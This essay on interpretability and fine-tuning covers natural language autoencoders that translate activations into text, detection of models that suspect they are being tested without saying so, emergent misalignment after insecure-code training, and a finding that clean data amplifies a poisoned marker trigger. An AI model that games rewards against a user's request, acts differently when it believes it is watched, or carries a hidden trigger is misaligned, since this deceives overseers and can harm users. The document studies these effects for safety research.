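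Single units may also be easier to understand than researchers thought. Cammarata helped to publish the finding, in *Zoom In*, that a network spread its car feature over units for dogs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he says he now thinks the team misread the circuit, because no later part of the network recovers the car feature from those units. He also retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer design improvements. At least 99% of the units in the new version's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original's.

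Cammarata estimates that about 90% of units in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% have two related jobs. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on how people treat weak activations and what they count as one job.

Even if he is right, the full description would be long. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million of these units, so a ten-word label for each would come to 16 million words. People who knew what to look up could use the labels like an encyclopedia, but they would be less likely to foresee a problem that nobody had thought to ask about.

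Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of networks' mechanisms, and attribution graphs came out of that work. Partly because complete accounts proved difficult, the team now gives priority to safety research that could be useful within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). This research has become more urgent because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor from their text. A team at Google DeepMind had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier (Smith and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

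Lindsey is more hopeful about translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already uses tools that do this in its monitoring, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

### How a program translates activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modified copies of a language model. One, the verbaliser, turns activations into text. The other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into activations. Training has these steps:

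1. Run the original model on a text and record the activations of one layer at one word.
2. Give them to the verbaliser, which writes four or five short descriptions.
3. Give only the descriptions to the reconstructor, which tries to recover the activations.
4. Adjust both copies so that the recovered activations come closer to the originals.

The score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}.$$

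Here $h$ is the list of original activations, $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ is the average over many texts. The double bars denote the distance between two lists. Suppose there are only two texts, and a single activation is 0 in one and 10 in the other. The average is 5, so always guessing 5 gives a squared error of 25. If the reconstructor returns 3 and 7, the squared error is 9 for both texts and the score is 1 − 9/25 = 0.64. The three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

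Descriptions can score well without being true or even readable. Suppose the verbaliser always writes "ships" when the model is processing a text about bread, and "bread" when the text is about ships. If the reconstructor has learned the same reversed code, the score is just as high. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this objection. A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activations, but the text may still misdescribe what they do.

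Two precautions make a reversed code unlikely. Before the main training, both copies train on summaries of real texts, which gives words roughly their usual meanings. A penalty then keeps the verbaliser's writing close to its initial style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French, and the score fell only slightly. This is good evidence against a code hidden in the wording or order, but weaker evidence against a consistent mistake about meaning, because translating a wrong word such as "ships" into French would preserve the mistake.

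### Checking whether the translation is true

The simplest check is to compare the descriptions with the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false claims, and further training did not make them rarer. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims repeated at several neighbouring words were also more likely to be true. The team therefore reads the descriptions for recurring themes. Comparing a description with the text can't confirm a claim about what the model is planning or has concluded.

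Researchers can test those claims by intervening on the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 read a line of verse ending in "grab it", the descriptions of its activations mentioned a rabbit before it wrote the next line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then ran the reconstructor on both versions. When they added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

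The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the change might simply have made that word more likely. Another test avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the prompt told the model that it would be rewarded for even numbers, and the model nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

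Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the altered state influences the choice, but point out that it might instead represent the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The difference hardly matters for predicting what the model will do after this edit, but it would matter in a new situation where the model believed something that wasn't in the instructions.

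The same difficulty affects a more important use, detecting when a model suspects it is being tested. On 10 of 16 sets of test questions, descriptions suggested this suspicion in more than 5% of the model's responses, and on seven of those sets the model never wrote that it was suspicious. Making the questions more realistic tended to reduce the signs of suspicion. But Šekrst and Geld argue that a state that only registers artificial wording would respond the same way.

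The verbaliser's description may also be a guess. The verbaliser is a copy of a language model, so it can draw on a great deal of general knowledge. If, partway through a recipe, it describes a plan to add butter, that detail may come from the activations or from what the verbaliser has learned about cooking. Experiments in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) are consistent with verbalisers drawing on their own knowledge. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lists the same problem as a limitation of its own work, in which the verbaliser and the monitored model start from the same base model.

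The verbaliser also writes up to about 500 words or pieces of words for each one the model reads, so a full translation of a page could be longer than a novel. Each description covers what one layer represents at one moment, but doesn't show how the network computes its answer. For now, people can best use the descriptions to form hypotheses that they then check in other ways.

One such hypothesis explained why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a prompt written entirely in English. The descriptions presented the user as really a speaker of that language well before the reply. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language, and they later found such examples. A person who knows about these examples needs no knowledge of the weights to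 expect the same mistake in other languages, or to expect it to become rarer if developers correct the examples.

### From training to behaviour

According to Barez and colleagues, people decide how a model learns but not what it learns. Simon and colleagues list four things that determine the result: the network's architecture, the data, the task that defines its loss, and the rule for updating the weights. Developers can inspect all four, so the result is hard to understand because of complexity rather than secrecy.

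Reasoning about training gives people a second causal story about a network. The data, task and learning rule cause the weights, and the weights cause the behaviour. A researcher can intervene by changing the data, task or learning rule and training the model again. To predict the result, a person tries to reason from that change to the behaviour without following the weights in between. Solvable models of learning support such predictions about speeds and average errors. Reasoning about training also leads people to expect a language model to decode likely sentences better than unlikely ones, because it learned by predicting common text.

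The training code is short, but the dataset is large. Lillicrap and Kording say that people can't communicate the data to one another, since nobody could take in a million images from descriptions. Fine-tuning is easier to reason about because it often uses a few thousand examples, which someone can read.

Even a small set of examples can fit more than one rule. Suppose we train the digit network further on 7s that all have a white dot in the corner. It could lower the loss by learning more about the shape of a 7 or by learning that a dot means "7". To predict its answer for a 4 with a dot, we need to know both what the examples contain and which rule training favours.

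### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) observes that developers normally expect fine-tuning on a narrow task to change how a model does that task and little else. A well-known exception is now called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, using 6,000 examples, and then tested it on eight selected questions about other subjects.

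The control experiments narrow down the cause:

| Further training of GPT-4o | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Insecure code, with no warning to the user | About 20% |
| Secure code | Close to 0% |
| Insecure code that the user requested for a security class | Close to 0% |

The third row matters because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites a study in which harmless fine-tuning increased harmful responses by 6.5% in one type of model. It therefore measures emergent misalignment as a difference:

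$$\Delta = \text{misalignment after insecure code} - \text{misalignment after secure code}.$$

In one example, two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 completed the same sentence. The version trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", and the version trained on insecure code wrote about confronting people with a gun.

The last row of the table shows that the flaws in the code were not enough to cause the effect. Someone reasoning only from the answers would have expected both sets of insecure code to produce the same result.

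Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident, and the researchers who rated it as very surprising knew how fine-tuning works. Their knowledge had evidently not led them to expect the result. A surprise rating is less informative than a probability forecast, however, because people can be surprised by a result they had thought possible.

Knowing the result doesn't make the next one easy to predict, either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt to repeat the experiment on 12 open-weight models that found consistent misalignment in only two. Another study it cites found misalignment rates well under 1%. According to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), insecure code has had this effect in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families only on versions specialised for programming. The same training data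 can therefore affect models differently, and a person who reads only the data can't tell which effect to expect.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, using 3,202 test items, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could differ considerably in what they did wrong. Someone who correctly predicted that a model would misbehave more often might still not know which kinds of misbehaviour to expect.

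### Did the explanations predict anything new?

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which offers a later explanation, sets out to show that training on insecure code damages what the model learned earlier about safe behaviour. If simply producing insecure code caused the damage, the control examples from the security class should have caused about as much. Supporters could reply that giving students the code they asked for doesn't conflict with safe behaviour, and so doesn't cause the damage. This would make the explanation fit the control result, but only after that result was known.

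In the other main explanation, the model is like an actor, and the examples teach it what sort of character it is playing. The persona feature that OpenAI's researchers found supports this explanation, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* likewise argues that the training uses characters the model could already represent. The explanation also fits the table better than simple damage does, because only the code written without a warning suggests a malicious character, though it too came after the table.

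A fairer test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict the results of training on different data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers trained GPT-4.1 to name birds using American names from 1838 that are no longer in use. The model began to respond like someone from the nineteenth century on other subjects. Old bird names are harmless, so the idea that training erodes a model's safety training gives no reason to expect this result. Someone who asked what kind of character would use those names could have guessed it. The effect was much weaker in open-weight models, so the guess would have worked less well for them.

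If a request for bad behaviour keeps the model from treating that behaviour as part of its character, developers should be able to limit the harm from bad training examples by adding such requests to them. Researchers have developed this into a method called inoculation prompting. It can reduce misbehaviour under ordinary prompts, but a model trained this way may still misbehave when a later prompt resembles the request. The explanation made it easier to foresee that the method would help, but someone who relied on it alone could easily have expected more complete protection.

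Neither explanation accounts for why only two of the 12 models showed the effect. To test whether an explanation helps, researchers could give it to some people and not to others, then ask everyone to predict the results of new fine-tuning experiments before they are run. Fine-tuning a small model takes little enough compute that they could repeat the test many times. The tests should include models that don't become misaligned, because otherwise people could do well by predicting misalignment every time.

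### Clean data that strengthens harmful data

In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues showed that adding good training examples to bad ones can strengthen the effect of the bad ones, although it seems obvious that it should weaken it. In several experiments, a set of harmful examples had little effect alone but produced a hidden bad behaviour when the researchers added clean examples of the same kind. The behaviour appeared mainly when a prompt contained a marker, such as a name, that all the harmful examples shared and the clean ones lacked.

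An everyday example illustrates the likely reason. Suppose someone gets a rash after every dinner of shellfish and wine. They can't tell which is responsible, and may blame the shellfish. If they then eat shellfish several times without wine and stay well, those dinners strengthen the connection between wine and rashes, and they have good reason to blame the wine.

Clarke and colleagues express the same idea as a simple regression. Let $a$ be the amount of the behaviour that the model connects with the type of task, and $b$ the amount it connects with the marker. The harmful examples contain both, so they determine only the sum:

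$$a + b = 1.$$

Training could satisfy this equation with a large $a$ and a small $b$, and Clarke and colleagues think it tends to. The marker then has little effect in other tasks. The clean examples contain the task without the marker or the behaviour, so they require $a = 0$. That leaves $b = 1$, which means the marker also produces the behaviour in other tasks.

Other results in the paper fit this explanation. In one series of experiments, the effect disappeared when the harmful examples had no marker. Clean examples from unrelated tasks did not produce it on their own, as we would expect if they provide no information about $a$. A small image classifier also showed the effect, so it doesn't depend on anything specific to language models or the characters they play. In the series that tested the marker, the effect also required a minimum number of harmful examples, even when there were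 many clean ones.

Once people know the explanation, they can make a qualitative prediction by asking what distinguishes the harmful examples from the rest, without calculating any weights. But they have to consider the whole training set. Someone who tested the harmful and clean examples separately could find that neither set produced the behaviour, and wrongly conclude that combining them was safe.
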